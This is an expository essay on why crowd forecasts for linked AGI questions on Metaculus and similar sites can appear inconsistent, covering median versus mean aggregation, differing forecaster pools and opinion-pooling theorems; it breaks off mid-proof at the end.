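# How aggregation and differing forecaster pools make AGI forecasts look inconsistent

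## Linked AGI questions and how a crowd forecast is computed

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do roughly the whole range of intellectual work that people do. Nobody knows when such a system will arrive, and researchers disagree about exactly what would count as one. People who must plan anyway often consult crowd forecasts, which are single numbers computed from many people's estimates. Forecasts from Metaculus, a website where volunteers assign probabilities to future events and are scored once the outcome is known, are among the most cited. Metaculus has many AGI questions, and some are linked by logic or arithmetic, so an answer to one limits the sensible answers to another. The published crowd answers to these linked questions are not always consistent with each other.

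*Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?*, a short 2023 post on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, describes one apparent inconsistency. The Metaculus crowd then expected the first "weakly general" AI system on April 14, 2026 and the first "general" one on January 26, 2031, about 57 months later. On another Metaculus question, *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be…* (casens, 2021), the crowd forecast 25.82 months between a weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI. Superintelligence seems harder to reach than general AI, so the forecast wait for it should, if anything, have been longer than 57 months, but it was less than half that.

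In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice*, a writer also could not reconcile an 11-year gap between weak and strong AI with a forecast of superintelligence about ten months after the first AGI. Someone replied that the Metaculus answers were inconsistent and that people had already pointed this out at least twice.

Different definitions may explain part of the discrepancy. To count as weakly general, one system must pass a Turing test (a conversation in which a machine tries to pass for a human) to the standard of an old chatbot prize, score 90% on a set of common-sense language puzzles, reach the 75th percentile of students on SAT mathematics, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play. To count as general, it must pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who are trying to identify the machine,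 use a robot to assemble a detailed scale model of a Ferrari, and reach set scores on a broad knowledge exam and on programming problems. The LessWrong post confirms that the gap question used the same definition of strong AI, but does not establish which definition of weak AGI it used. If the gap question used a harder definition of weak AGI than the date question, that milestone would come later, and a shorter gap would be consistent with the forecast dates. Thirty-one months is a lot for a difference in definition to explain, but the three crowd forecasts alone cannot rule it out.

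Commenters on the post had four other explanations:

- Different people may have answered the different questions, with different ideas about AI, and some may not have known that the other questions existed.
- Forecasters forget to update. This mattered more than usual at the time, because the crowd was moving fast: The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* has the general AI date going from mid-2057 to October 2031 within a year.
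- Medians do not subtract. Even if the same people answered all three questions, and each of them was consistent, the median gap need not equal the difference between the median dates.
- The crowd may simply have been wrong, with too few people, too weakly motivated, to find the error and profit from fixing it.

Judging between these takes some knowledge of what forecasters enter on the site and what happens to it afterwards.

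### What forecasters enter

A binary question has a yes or no answer, and each forecaster enters one probability. An example is whether a for-profit corporation will build the first AGI.

On a date question, forecasters use sliders to shape a curve that spreads their probability over a range of dates. A single number couldn't show that a forecaster thinks an early arrival is likely but still takes a very late one seriously. On many questions, forecasters can also leave some probability beyond the last date shown. The result is most useful when drawn as a cumulative distribution, a curve that shows the probability that the event will have happened by each date. This curve never falls, and the date at which it reaches 50% is the median date. The forecaster thinks the event is equally likely to happen before or after that date.

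On June 20, 2026, the Metaculus crowd forecast for general AI had a 25% point of March 20, 2029, a median of February 2033, and a 75% point of June 2041. The cumulative probability took about four years to rise from 25% to 50%, and more than eight to rise from 50% to 75%. AGI forecasts tend to have this long late tail, which causes considerable trouble when people compare or subtract dates.

A multiple-choice question on Metaculus lists several outcomes, exactly one of which must occur, and the site requires each forecaster's probabilities to add up to 100%. A question group puts several separate questions on one page. According to the site's *FAQ*, forecasters may skip any question in a group, and the crowd's probabilities need not add up to 100% even when only one of the outcomes can happen. In a conditional pair, forecasters estimate the chance of one event twice, once assuming that another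 event happens and once assuming that it does not.

### From many answers to one number

Metaculus calls its crowd forecast the Community Prediction and bases it on the median, the middle value when the answers are listed in order. In an example from its FAQ, Alex gives an event 80% and Bailey gives it 60%, so the median is halfway between them, at 70%. Cedar then joins with 20%, which makes Bailey's 60% the median. When Bailey withdraws, only 80% and 20% remain, and the crowd forecast falls to 50%, even though neither remaining forecaster gave that figure and nobody has changed their mind.

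On real questions, the site counts only each person's latest answer, called the standing forecast, and gives newer ones more weight. On a date question, it merges the individual forecast curves into one crowd curve and displays the date at which that curve reaches 50%. "Median" can therefore refer to the middle of one person's forecast or to the median across people, and the two are easy to confuse. One reader of the 2023 post asked whether the Metaculus timelines represented forecasters' averages or their medians, and the commenter who had brought up medians did not know.

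An expert survey is simpler. The organizers choose whom to ask, send them a questionnaire and usually publish the median reply. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* revisits a 2016 survey of 352 AI researchers, whose aggregate forecasts were 2021.5 for AI folding laundry as well as the best humans and 2051 for it matching the top competitors in the Putnam mathematics contest. Since the answers arrive in one short period, the result does not mix old opinions with new ones.

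The Forecasting Research Institute collects forecasts in waves from LEAP, a panel of experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record on earlier questions. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reports that the wave of April and May 2026 produced a median of 2050 for AGI. The panel's AGI must outperform experts in the top tenth at 90% of non-physical tasks, for at most five times what a human costs. The 2050 date is far later than any recent Metaculus forecast. But the Metaculus milestone involves a robot, among other differences, and reaching either milestone doesn't guarantee reaching the other, so the two dates can differ without contradiction.

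In a prediction market, people trade shares that pay a fixed amount, say one dollar, if the event happens, rather than submitting probabilities. Someone who thinks the event is 70% likely will buy at 60 cents, which pushes the price up, and someone who thinks it is 50% likely will sell. The price at which trading settles serves as the crowd's probability, and people who stake more money move it further. Sites may also report different statistics. Manifold, where people bet play money, hosts a copy of the Metaculus general AI question with the same criteria, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* At one point it showed an "expected" year of 2036, which is a mean, the average of all possible years weighted by their probability. A long tail of late years pulls the mean well past the median, so this 2036 and an earlier Metaculus median could describe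 the same beliefs.

Metaculus is not a market, which weakens the idea that someone should have profited from the 2023 error. In a market, one trader with enough money can close a gap between two prices and profit from it. A Metaculus forecaster who spots the contradiction can correct their own answers and hope for a better score, but one corrected answer among well over a thousand barely moves the median. The contradiction could therefore persist even after many forecasters noticed it.

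### Four ties between questions

A milestone that includes another cannot come before it. If general AI has arrived by 2030, weakly general AI should have arrived by then too, so the cumulative curve for general AI must lie at or below the curve for weakly general AI on every date. The median date for general AI is then no earlier than the median for weakly general AI. The literal criteria don't quite guarantee this order. *Montezuma's Revenge* is on the weak list but not the strong one, so a system could in principle pass every test for general AI without ever having learned the game, though this almost certainly won't happen.

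The probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes must total 100% if the outcomes cover every possibility, and less if they leave something out. In a question list from the second half of 2026, Metaculus gave 87% to a for-profit corporation developing the first AGI and 11% to a government project. If no developer counts as both, 2% remains for universities, charities and everyone else, which is small but possible.

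Manifold's small market *When will a fast take-off scenario occur?* asked when AGI would lead to a world-changing superintelligence within six months. Its prices were 20% for "before 2030" and 84% for "after 2030 or never", which add up to 104% when they should add up to 100%. Anyone could have bet against both outcomes at a cost of 96 for a sure payout of 100, but evidently nobody thought a profit of 4 units of play money was worth the trouble. The market also priced "before 2025" at 1.3% and "before 2026" at 1.2%, even though anything that happens before 2025 also happens before 2026.

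**Gap.** In any single future, the gap between two events is the later date minus the earlier one. If weakly general AI comes in March 2028 and general AI in March 2031, the gap is 36 months. Similarly, a person's mean forecast for the gap equals the difference between their mean forecasts for the two dates. Their median forecast for the gap may not equal the difference between their median dates. The 2023 case appears to be one in which the forecast gap failed to match the difference between the forecast dates.

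**Product.** The probability that two things both happen equals the probability of one times the probability of the other given the one:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

In October 2025, the Metaculus page for casens's question also showed crowd estimates of the existential risk from AGI, which were 40% if AGI arrived from 2025 through 2029 and 29% if it arrived in the 2030s. That month, the crowd gave general AI a 25% chance of arriving by October 2028 and a 50% chance by June 2033, so the chance of arrival by the end of 2029 was between 25% and 50%. Multiplying that range by 40% gives a probability of 10% to 20% that AGI arrives from 2025 through 2029 and causes an existential catastrophe. The forecast on a separate crowd question about that joint event should fall in the same range, provided that "AGI" means the same thing throughout.

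The condition has to match as well. Metaculus has another question on whether humans will be extinct five years after AGI, and in 2026 it stood at 1%. That is far below 40% and 29%, but the question is also narrower. Existential risk, as most writers use the term, includes permanent disasters that leave people alive, and it has no five-year limit. The rest of the gap may be real disagreement. The questions had 168 and 104 forecasters, who were not necessarily the same people.

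### Coherent people and coherent crowds

A set of forecasts is coherent when it follows the rules of probability and the relationships between the questions. One can check the coherence of a single person's answers or of the numbers a platform publishes, and passing one check does not guarantee passing the other.

Suppose Ada gives an 80% chance that a company builds the first AGI and a 30% chance that anyone else does, for a total of 110%. Ben gives 70% and 20%, for a total of 90%. Both forecasts are incoherent because they don't add up to 100%, but their averages, 75% and 25%, do. Published medians can also be incoherent when taken together, even if every forecaster is coherent.

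This is why a contradiction between crowd forecasts needs to be explained before anyone draws conclusions from it. It is an aggregation artifact if it comes from how the platform combined the answers rather than from any forecaster's beliefs, and a genuine inconsistency if individual forecasters gave contradictory answers. The 2023 shortfall would be an artifact if it arose because the difference between two medians need not equal the median difference, or because different people answered different questions. If it was an error that nobody bothered to fix, it could be a genuine inconsistency. Forgotten updates are hard to classify, because someone who revised a date in 2023 but left a 2021 answer on the gap question has two contradictory answers on record but may never have believed both at once.

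All three questions from the 2023 post are still open. The table compares the post's figures with three later readings. The October 2025 row comes from the page for the oldest question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (Anthony, 2020), and the two 2026 rows come from Metaculus' question lists.

| Date of reading | Weakly general AI | General AI | Months between the dates | Crowd answer on the gap, in months |
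|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | April 14, 2026 | January 26, 2031 | 57 | 25.82 |
| October 30, 2025 | October 17, 2027 | June 2033 | 68 | 32.8 |
| June 20, 2026 | June 23, 2028 | February 2033 | 56 | – |
| Between July 26 and October 26, 2026 | September 3, 2027 | November 8, 2030 | 38 | 28.1 |

The wording of the general AI question has changed slightly over these years, so the rows are not perfectly comparable. The version in the 2023 post required a 90% average on the knowledge exam and at least 75% on every subject, while the February 2026 copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* requires only the average.

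Even so, the shortfall has shrunk, from 31 months in 2023 and 35 in October 2025 to about 10 in the latest reading. Almost all of the change since October 2025 came from the general AI date, which moved more than two and a half years earlier, while the weakly general date moved by six weeks. The expected wait calculated by subtracting the two dates therefore fell by almost half, while the crowd's direct answer on the gap changed by less than five months.

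In that latest reading, Metaculus counted about 1,800 forecasters on weakly general AI, 1,900 on general AI and 357 on the gap, so at most 357 people had forecasts on all three.

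## Why summaries of consistent forecasts can contradict each other

Most of the forecasters on the two date questions never answered the gap question, so differences between the forecaster pools may explain part of the mismatch. But crowd forecasts can contradict each other even when the same people answer every question, each person's forecasts are coherent, each person's weight stays the same, and one rule combines all the answers. Whether this can happen depends on how the questions are related. If every forecaster puts one milestone before another, the combined forecasts always keep that order. If the rule is the median, the combined forecast for a sum or gap may not match the combined forecasts for its parts. For products, this mismatch can occur even if the rule is the average.

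### Order

If no forecaster expects general AI before weakly general AI, the mean date for general AI can't be earlier either, because the difference between the two means equals the average gap between each forecaster's two dates, and none of those gaps is negative.

The proof for medians is slightly longer. Sort the forecasters' dates for general AI from earliest to latest, and pick the date in position k. At least k people expect general AI by that date. They all expect weakly general AI by then as well, so at least k of the dates for weakly general AI are no later than the chosen date. If we now sort the dates for weakly general AI, position k must hold the chosen date or an earlier one. In symbols, with w for weakly general AI, g for general AI and a bracketed subscript for the position in the sorted list:

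if wᵢ ≤ gᵢ for every forecaster i, then w₍ₖ₎ ≤ g₍ₖ₎ for every k

This covers the middle position, or both middle positions if the number of forecasters is even, so the medians are in the right order. If forecasters are weighted unequally, the same proof works with weights in place of numbers of people.

The same reasoning applies to probabilities. No coherent forecaster gives general AI a higher chance of arriving by 2035 than weakly general AI, so the crowd's median and mean probabilities for general AI can't be higher either. This holds for every date, so the crowd's cumulative curve for general AI never rises above its curve for weakly general AI.

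If a platform shows the stronger milestone arriving first, either some forecasters have put the milestones in the wrong order, or the forecasters, their weights or the combining rule differ between the two questions. Taking the median cannot reverse the order by itself. The combining rule can differ even within one site, since Metaculus combines date forecasts and yes-or-no forecasts differently.

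### Sums

Ada, Ben and Cleo each forecast who will build the first AGI. Each is confident and gives probabilities that add up to 100%.

| | A company | A government | Someone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 80% | 10% | 10% | 100% |
| Ben | 10% | 80% | 10% | 100% |
| Cleo | 10% | 10% | 80% | 100% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| Mean | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 100% |

The medians total 30%, which would leave a 70% chance that nobody builds the first AGI. Two of the three people give each outcome 10%, so its median is 10% no matter how high the third person's forecast is. Medians can also total more than 100%. If the three forecasts were (45, 45, 10), (45, 10, 45) and (10, 45, 45), every median would be 45% and the total would be 135%. With three people and three outcomes, the medians can add up to anything from 0% to 150%.

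The medians of consistent forecasts can fail to add up to 100% only when there are three or more outcomes. With two, whoever gives the highest probability to "yes" gives the lowest to "no", so the same person has the median forecast for both, and the two medians add up to 100%.

If each forecaster's probabilities add up to 100%, their averages do too, however many outcomes there are, because adding up the average probabilities gives the same result as averaging everyone's totals. Pettigrew (2017), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, shows this for averages with any fixed weights and also considers forecasters who are incoherent themselves. In his example, Amira gives 50% to a flu pandemic in 2019 and 10% to no pandemic, while Benito gives 20% and 60%. With a weight of 0.4 on Amira and 0.6 on Benito, the averages are 32% and 40%, which add up to only 72%. So if a crowd average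 uses the same people and weights for every outcome and still doesn't total 100%, at least one person's forecasts don't either. This isn't true of medians, which can fail to total 100% even when every forecaster's probabilities do.

Metaculus warns that the crowd forecasts in a question group "are not constrained to sum to 100%". When exactly one of the options must occur, it recommends the multiple-choice format, in which each forecaster receives one score for the whole question rather than one per item.

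That format requires each forecaster's answers to total 100%, but the medians can still miss that total, as they do for Ada, Ben and Cleo. A site that starts from medians has to adjust them afterwards, most simply by dividing each one by their total. In the table, this would turn every 10% into 33.3%, which matches the mean, but the two methods usually give different results. If the forecasts were (70, 20, 10), (60, 10, 30) and (10, 50, 40), the medians would be 60%, 20% and 30%, and rescaling would make them 54.5%, 18.2% and 27.3%. The means would be 46.7%, 26.7% and 26.7%. Both sets are coherent, but they differ by about eight points on the most likely outcome. A more careful method is to search for the nearest coherent forecast, as in Hess and Levine (2024), *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*.

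### Gaps

Now all three people forecast a date for weakly general AI and a later date for general AI. Each person's gap is exactly the difference between their two dates.

| | Weakly general AI | General AI | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 2027 | 2028 | 1 |
| Ben | 2029 | 2045 | 16 |
| Cleo | 2035 | 2036 | 1 |
| Median | 2029 | 2036 | 1 |
| Mean | 2030⅓ | 2036⅓ | 6 |

The median dates are seven years apart, but the median gap is one year. The two figures differ because the median dates come from different people. Ben gave 2029 and Cleo gave 2036, and nobody expects a seven-year gap. With means, the difference between the average dates always equals the average gap.

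The median gap can also be longer than the gap between the median dates. If Ada had said 2026 and 2033, Ben 2032 and 2033, and Cleo 2033 and 2045, the median dates would be one year apart, but the median gap would be seven years.

Two median dates only loosely constrain the median gap. Suppose that it is 2026, that neither milestone has arrived, and that the medians are 2029 and 2036. The median gap could then be anything from zero to ten years. It would be zero if, for instance, Ada expected both milestones in 2027, Cleo expected both in 2036, and Ben kept his dates of 2029 and 2045. It can't be more than ten years because, among any odd number of forecasters, more than half have a gap at least as long as the median gap, and more than half expect general AI by 2036. At least one person must belong to both majorities, and that person's gap has to fit between 2026 and 2036.

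Coherent forecasters could therefore have produced the 2023 mismatch. Checking whether they did would require their individual answers, not just the medians.

The example would also work with one person. Suppose Ada considers three scenarios equally likely. In the first, progress is fast throughout, with weakly general AI arriving in 2027 and general AI in 2028. In the second, weakly general AI arrives in 2029, but robotics delays general AI until 2045. In the third, nothing much happens until weakly general AI arrives in 2035, and general AI follows in 2036. These are the three rows of the table. Her median for weakly general AI is 2029, her median for general AI is 2036, and her median for the gap is one year. If she enters all three medians on a forecasting site, anyone who subtracts her dates will get a gap of seven years and think she has contradicted herself, even though all three medians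 follow from the same scenarios.

To tell whether a forecaster is inconsistent, a reader has to know their whole forecast, or at least which dates for one milestone they pair with which dates for another. A Metaculus date question doesn't record these pairings because it collects a probability distribution for one milestone at a time.

Platforms can't always publish a mean date for AGI's arrival. A forecaster who thinks AGI might never arrive has no mean date, and one who leaves 10% of their probability beyond the last date on the slider hasn't given enough information to calculate one. Platforms can still calculate the median in both cases, as long as less than half of the probability is on "never" or beyond the last date.

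### Products

Averages can also contradict each other when one of the questions is conditional. Suppose Ada gives AGI a 90% chance of arriving by 2040 and a 90% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. Ben gives 10% for both.

| | AGI by 2040 | Catastrophe, if AGI arrives by 2040 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Ben | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Mean | 50% | 50% | 41% |

The crowd's average for both events is 41%, but multiplying its other two averages gives 25%. The difference arises because the person who thinks AGI is likely also thinks it is dangerous. In general, if x is each person's probability for the condition and y their conditional probability:

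mean of xy = (mean of x) × (mean of y) + covariance of x and y

The covariance measures whether people who are above average on one question tend to be above average on the other. It is the average, across people, of the product of each person's differences from the mean on the two questions. Ada is 40 points above the mean on both questions and Ben is 40 points below on both, so each product is 0.16. The covariance is therefore 0.16, or 16 percentage points, which is the difference between 41% and 25%.

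If Ada instead gave the two events probabilities of 90% and 10%, and Ben gave them 10% and 90%, the covariance would be minus 16%. Each would give a 9% chance of both events happening, so the crowd's average would also be 9%, but the product of the averages for the separate events would still be 25%. Medians can disagree in the same way. If Cleo joined them with forecasts of 50% and 50%, the median forecast for both events happening would be 9%, while the medians for the separate events would still multiply to 25%.

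This weakens any estimate made by multiplying crowd forecasts, such as the 10% to 20% chance that AGI arrives from 2025 through 2029 and causes an existential catastrophe. Even if no forecaster has made a mistake, asking them directly about the joint event should produce a higher figure than the product if the people who expect AGI soonest are also the most worried about it, and a lower one if they are mostly optimists.

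There is a conditional probability that fits the other two averages. It is 41% divided by 50%, or 82%. One can also reach it by averaging the conditional answers with a weight for each person equal to the probability they give to the condition:

(90% × 90% + 10% × 10%) ÷ (90% + 10%) = 82%

Ada's forecast gets nine times the weight of Ben's here because she gives nine times as much probability to AGI arriving by 2040. A platform that treats "if AGI arrives, will there be a catastrophe?" like any other question, and weights the two forecasters equally, will publish 50%.

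### Why only fixed averages preserve sums

Averages are the only rules that can combine the answers to each question separately and always produce totals of 100%, according to a theorem from the early 1980s. Replacing the median with another formula that isn't an average would therefore not solve the problem. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, a survey of methods for combining probabilities, credit the theorem to János Aczél and Carl Wagner (1980) and to Kevin McConway (1981).

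The theorem has two conditions. One is that the crowd's probability for an event depends only on what people think about that event, and not on their answers about anything else. The other is that if everyone has exactly the same forecast, the crowd has it too. If there are at least three possible outcomes, the only rules that satisfy both conditions and always give coherent results are linear pools, which means weighted averages with the same weights for every event. (Following a single person on everything counts as a linear pool, with all the weight on that person.)

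Here is a short proof for three outcomes. Let x be the list of everyone's probabilities for an outcome, and let D₁, D₂ and D₃ be the rules that turn such lists into crowd probabilities for outcomes 1, 2 and 3. If everyone gives an outcome 0%, its crowd probability is also 0%.

1. Suppose everyone gives outcome 2 no chance, so that the lists are x, 0 and 1 − x. The crowd's total must be 100%, so D₁(x) + D₃(1 − x) = 1. Now suppose everyone gives outcome 1 no chance, so that the lists are 0, x and 1 − x. Then D₂(x) + D₃(1 − x) = 1. Comparing these shows that D₁ and D₂ are the same rule. The same argument works for any other pair, so there is only one rule, D.
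2. With lists x, y and 1 − x − y, coherence requires D(x) + D(y) + D(1 − x − y) = 1. With lists x + y, 0 and 1 − x − y, it requires D(x + y) + D(1 − x − y) = 1. Therefore D(x + y) = D(x) + D(y).
3. A rule that adds up in this way, and never leaves the range from 0 to 1, has to be a weighted sum: D(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. Each weight is the probability the crowd would give an outcome if that person gave it 100% and everyone else gave it 0%. The weights add up to 1 because a unanimous 100% must remain 100%.

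The median fails at step 2. In the table of AGI builders, the median is 10% for a company and 10% for a government. But Ada and Ben each give 90% to "a company or a government", and Cleo gives 20%, so the median for the combined event is 90%.

Other versions of the theorem use different conditions. Wagner showed in 1982 that applying one formula to every event is enough to force averaging. *Consensus in Motion* (2025) restates the result with the condition that the group must be certain of anything all its members are certain of.

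Requiring the same weights for every event prevents giving forecasters more weight on the topics they know best. Suppose Ada knows technology companies well and Ben knows governments well, so Ada gets three quarters of the weight on the company outcome and Ben gets three quarters on the government outcome. If Ada's forecast is (80, 10, 10) and Ben's is (10, 80, 10), both outcomes get 62.5%. "Someone else" gets 10% whatever the weights, so the total is 135%. Dietrich and List call it unfortunate that the weights can't reflect expertise in this way. The result applies to any platform where the same person counts for more on one question than on another, whatever the reason.

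The theorem assumes that the crowd gives a probability to every combination of outcomes, but real platforms ask about far fewer. Dietrich and List (2017), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one*, worked out when the conclusion still holds. It doesn't hold for a chain of events in which each includes the one before, such as AGI by 2030, by 2035 and by 2040. Many rules are coherent on a chain, including one of their examples, which squares a weighted average. The median is also coherent on a chain, so it preserves the order of two milestones.

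Some lists contain three or more statements that can't all be true together, but could be if any one of them were dropped. "No company builds the first AGI", "no government builds it" and "nobody else builds it" are an example if someone is going to build it. For such lists, the linear pool is the only pooling rule left under a somewhat stronger unanimity condition. A platform can therefore safely use medians for a series of "by what year" questions, but medians can give inconsistent probabilities when it asks who, how or which.

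### Geometric means of odds

Many people who study forecasting prefer another rule, the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 80% means odds of 4 to 1. The rule multiplies the odds from n forecasts and takes the nth root of the product, which is the square root for two forecasts. Neyman (2024) explains in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* that the rule is appealing because the logarithm of the odds is the natural unit for the strength of evidence, so the rule averages the evidence rather than the probabilities.

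With three outcomes, unlike on a single yes-or-no question, it matters whether one combines the forecasts for each outcome separately or for all outcomes together. The joint method, called the logarithmic pool, takes the geometric mean of the probabilities for each outcome and then rescales the results to total 100%. The table shows Neyman's example of two weather forecasts, along with the result of treating each outcome as a separate question.

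| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Linear pool | Geometric mean of odds, each outcome separately | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 60% | 75% | 67.5% | 68% | 75% |
| Cloudy | 36% | 5% | 20.5% | 15% | 15% |
| Rainy | 4% | 20% | 12% | 9% | 10% |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92% | 100% |

The theorem implies that some rule of this kind must lose probability, and the separate version loses 8%. The logarithmic pool is coherent, but only because it breaks the condition that each event is treated separately. Its rescaling makes the crowd's probability of sunshine depend on how the experts divide the remaining probability between cloud and rain. Merging "cloudy" and "rainy" into "not sunny" would lower the pooled probability of sunshine from 75% to 68%, even if neither expert changed their mind.

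*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes the same defect in general terms. If C means "A or B", and A and B can't both happen, one can combine the forecasts for C directly, or combine those for A and B separately and add the results. Both methods give the same answer with the linear pool but not with the logarithmic pool.

This makes it awkward for a site like Metaculus, where different people write linked questions years apart. Before publishing a crowd forecast on one question, the site would have to decide which other questions belong to the same set, and each new question could change the published forecasts for the old ones.

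### Votes, the yes-or-no version

Philosophers and legal scholars have found the same problem in committees that vote on connected propositions. Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo now say only yes or no.

| | AGI arrives by 2035 | A company builds the first AGI | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cleo | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person's answers are consistent, but the majority accepts each statement while rejecting the claim that both are true. This is called the discursive dilemma, or doctrinal paradox. It is a case of taking the median, because if "yes" means 100% and "no" means 0%, the median of three answers is the majority's answer.

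List and Pettit (2001), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that this problem extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can accept every consistent set of individual judgments, treat all people alike, treat all propositions alike and always return a consistent set of group judgments. Their 2004 paper, *Aggregating sets of judgments*, compares this theorem with a second impossibility result.

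The conditions are much like those for probabilities, but the probability theorem yields a usable rule and this one yields none. Dietrich and List explain that a weighted average of yeses and noes, counted as 1s and 0s, usually lies between 0 and 1, and a committee that must say yes or no can't report 0.67. The only weighted average that always gives a definite answer puts all the weight on one person, which makes that person a dictator. Forecasters can avoid this problem by averaging because they are allowed to report a probability between 0 and 1.

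### The case for medians all the same

Even if averaging is the only way to handle questions separately and keep the sums right, people still publish medians, mainly because outliers affect them less. Metaculus describes its crowd forecast as one that should respond to large shifts in opinion but remain "fairly insensitive to outliers". If Ben had entered 2445 instead of 2045 for general AI in the table of dates, by mistake or as a joke, the median would stay at 2036, but the mean would jump from 2036 to about 2170.

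Outliers may be deliberate. A forecaster who wants to lower the crowd's probability can always lower the average a little by entering 1% instead of 20%, but this doesn't change the median if 20% is already below it. The median's resistance to this kind of manipulation is useful on a site that anyone can join, where questions may stay open for decades before anyone is scored.

The property that makes the median resistant to outliers also makes it incoherent, though. Each 80% in the table of AGI builders looks like an outlier on its own question, so it has little effect on the median. Only someone who looks at all three questions can see that this has happened to everybody's main opinion.

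The case from accuracy is weaker. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, so lower is better. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. On about 850 resolved yes-or-no Metaculus questions, with newer forecasts weighted more heavily, the median scored 0.121, the mean 0.122 and the geometric mean of odds 0.116. For questions that resolved in 2021, Metaculus reports that its median-based crowd forecast scored 0.108, nearly the same as the 0.107 for a model that weighted and adjusted each forecaster individually.

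The median is as accurate as a plain average or only a little less so, and it is probably slightly less accurate than the geometric mean. But these scores measure accuracy on one question at a time. A set of medians that totals 30% could score reasonably well on each question and still be useless as a description of who will build AGI. The tests also used questions that had already resolved, while the questions about when AGI arrives have not.

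### What the linear pool gives up

Besides being sensitive to outliers, the linear pool makes poor use of confident knowledge that something won't happen. In an example from Neyman, a monster is hiding under one of three beds. One expert looks under bed 1, sees nothing, and gives that bed 0.04% and the other two 49.98% each. Another expert does the same for bed 2. Together they have almost ruled out beds 1 and 2, but the linear pool gives bed 3 only 49.98%. The logarithmic pool gives it about 94.6%. Neyman suggests that this may be why logarithmic pooling typically does better than linear pooling on real forecasts.

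Neither kind of pool properly accounts for separate evidence that points the same way. Neyman imagines a coin whose chance of landing heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Two experts each see one flip land heads, and both put the chance of heads on the next flip at two thirds. That is the right combined forecast if they saw the same flip, but if they saw different flips it should be three quarters, because together they have seen two heads. Means, medians and geometric means give two thirds in both cases. Some researchers therefore move the combined forecast further from the prior, which they call extremizing, but how far to move it depends on how much evidence the forecasters share.

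Averaging forecasts also causes a problem when new information arrives. Ada gave AGI by 2040 a 90% chance, and a catastrophe a 90% chance if AGI arrives. Ben gave 10% for each. Suppose AGI does arrive by 2040. Ada now gives a catastrophe 90% and Ben gives it 10%, so their average is 50%. But someone who had adopted their average forecast beforehand, with 50% for AGI and 41% for both events, would now give a catastrophe 82%. The result depends on whether one averages before or after the news. Dietrich and List point out that someone with relevant information could therefore manipulate the crowd's forecast by choosing when to release it. Logarithmic pooling gives the same result whether one pools before or after the news.

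With the same numbers, a linear pool can also make unrelated events look connected. Suppose Ada and Ben agree that two events are unrelated, but Ada gives each one 90% and Ben gives each one 10%. The pool gives each event 50% and both together 41%, when the figure for both should be 25% if the events are unrelated. This is a common reason for rejecting linear pools, along with how they respond to new information, although *Aggregating Learned Probabilistic Beliefs* (2013) argues that the rejection may have been too hasty. The false connection seems the less serious of the two problems. Dietrich and List note that logarithmic pools have it too, and they doubt that a group should always preserve its members' agreement that two events are unrelated, since events can look unrelated by accident.

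Another objection applies to any method that pools each question separately, whether by averages or by medians. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) describes someone who consults two professors and includes a question about whether Richard Nixon was an extraterrestrial. He plans to ignore any professor who gives this a positive probability. The plan is sensible, but no rule that pools each question separately can carry it out, because a person's answer to one question can't affect the weight given to their answer on another. Linked AGI questions can serve as a similar test. A forecaster who predicts general AI before weakly general AI has probably not thought carefully about either, but pooling each question separately still counts both answers in full.

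Handling each question separately is simple, though, and it prevents another kind of manipulation. Dietrich and List observe that if each crowd probability depends only on answers to its own question, nobody can shift it by adding or removing other questions. On balance, they think the linear pool is defensible as a fair procedure, but not as the best use of the forecasters' evidence.

A rule for combining forecasts can give the same result whether new information is added before or after combining, or it can let one merge or split outcomes freely, but no rule does both except following a single forecaster. Dennis Lindley, and also Christian Genest and James Zidek, questioned whether that matters. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* reports their argument that a combined forecast isn't any one person's belief, so there is no reason to expect it to behave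 like one. That is a good answer for people who look up a single crowd forecast, but it doesn't help those who subtract one crowd date from another to plan for the years in between. They are treating the crowd as a single person, and they may prepare for a seven-year gap when every forecaster expected either one year or sixteen.

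## Median dates and median probabilities

A platform can ask both when a milestone will arrive and how likely it is to arrive by a given year. If the same people answer both questions consistently and their answers are weighted the same way, the median date and the median probability always match, even though medians can contradict each other on totals, gaps and products. If the published figures conflict, something other than the question format differs between them. The platform may have averaged one set of answers instead of taking its median, one question may assume that AGI will arrive, or one of the figures may not be a probability of the event.

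### Why the two medians match

Suppose five people forecast when general AI will arrive, and their median dates are the starts of 2028, 2029, 2033, 2040 and 2060. The median of these dates is the start of 2033. If the same five people give the probability that general AI arrives by then, the first two answer more than 50%, the third exactly 50%, and the last two less, so the median answer is 50%. For a date one day earlier, only the first two give at least 50%, so the median answer is below 50%. The median probability therefore reaches 50% on the median date.

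The general proof counts people in the same way. Take an odd number of forecasters, and let k be the smallest majority, such as three out of five. Write Fᵢ(t) for the probability that forecaster i gives to arrival by date t, and dᵢ for the first date at which that probability reaches some level p. Each person's curve is continuous and never falls, so Fᵢ(t) is at least p exactly when dᵢ is no later than t. The following statements are then all equivalent:

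1. The median of the probabilities Fᵢ(t) is at least p.
2. At least k forecasters have Fᵢ(t) ≥ p.
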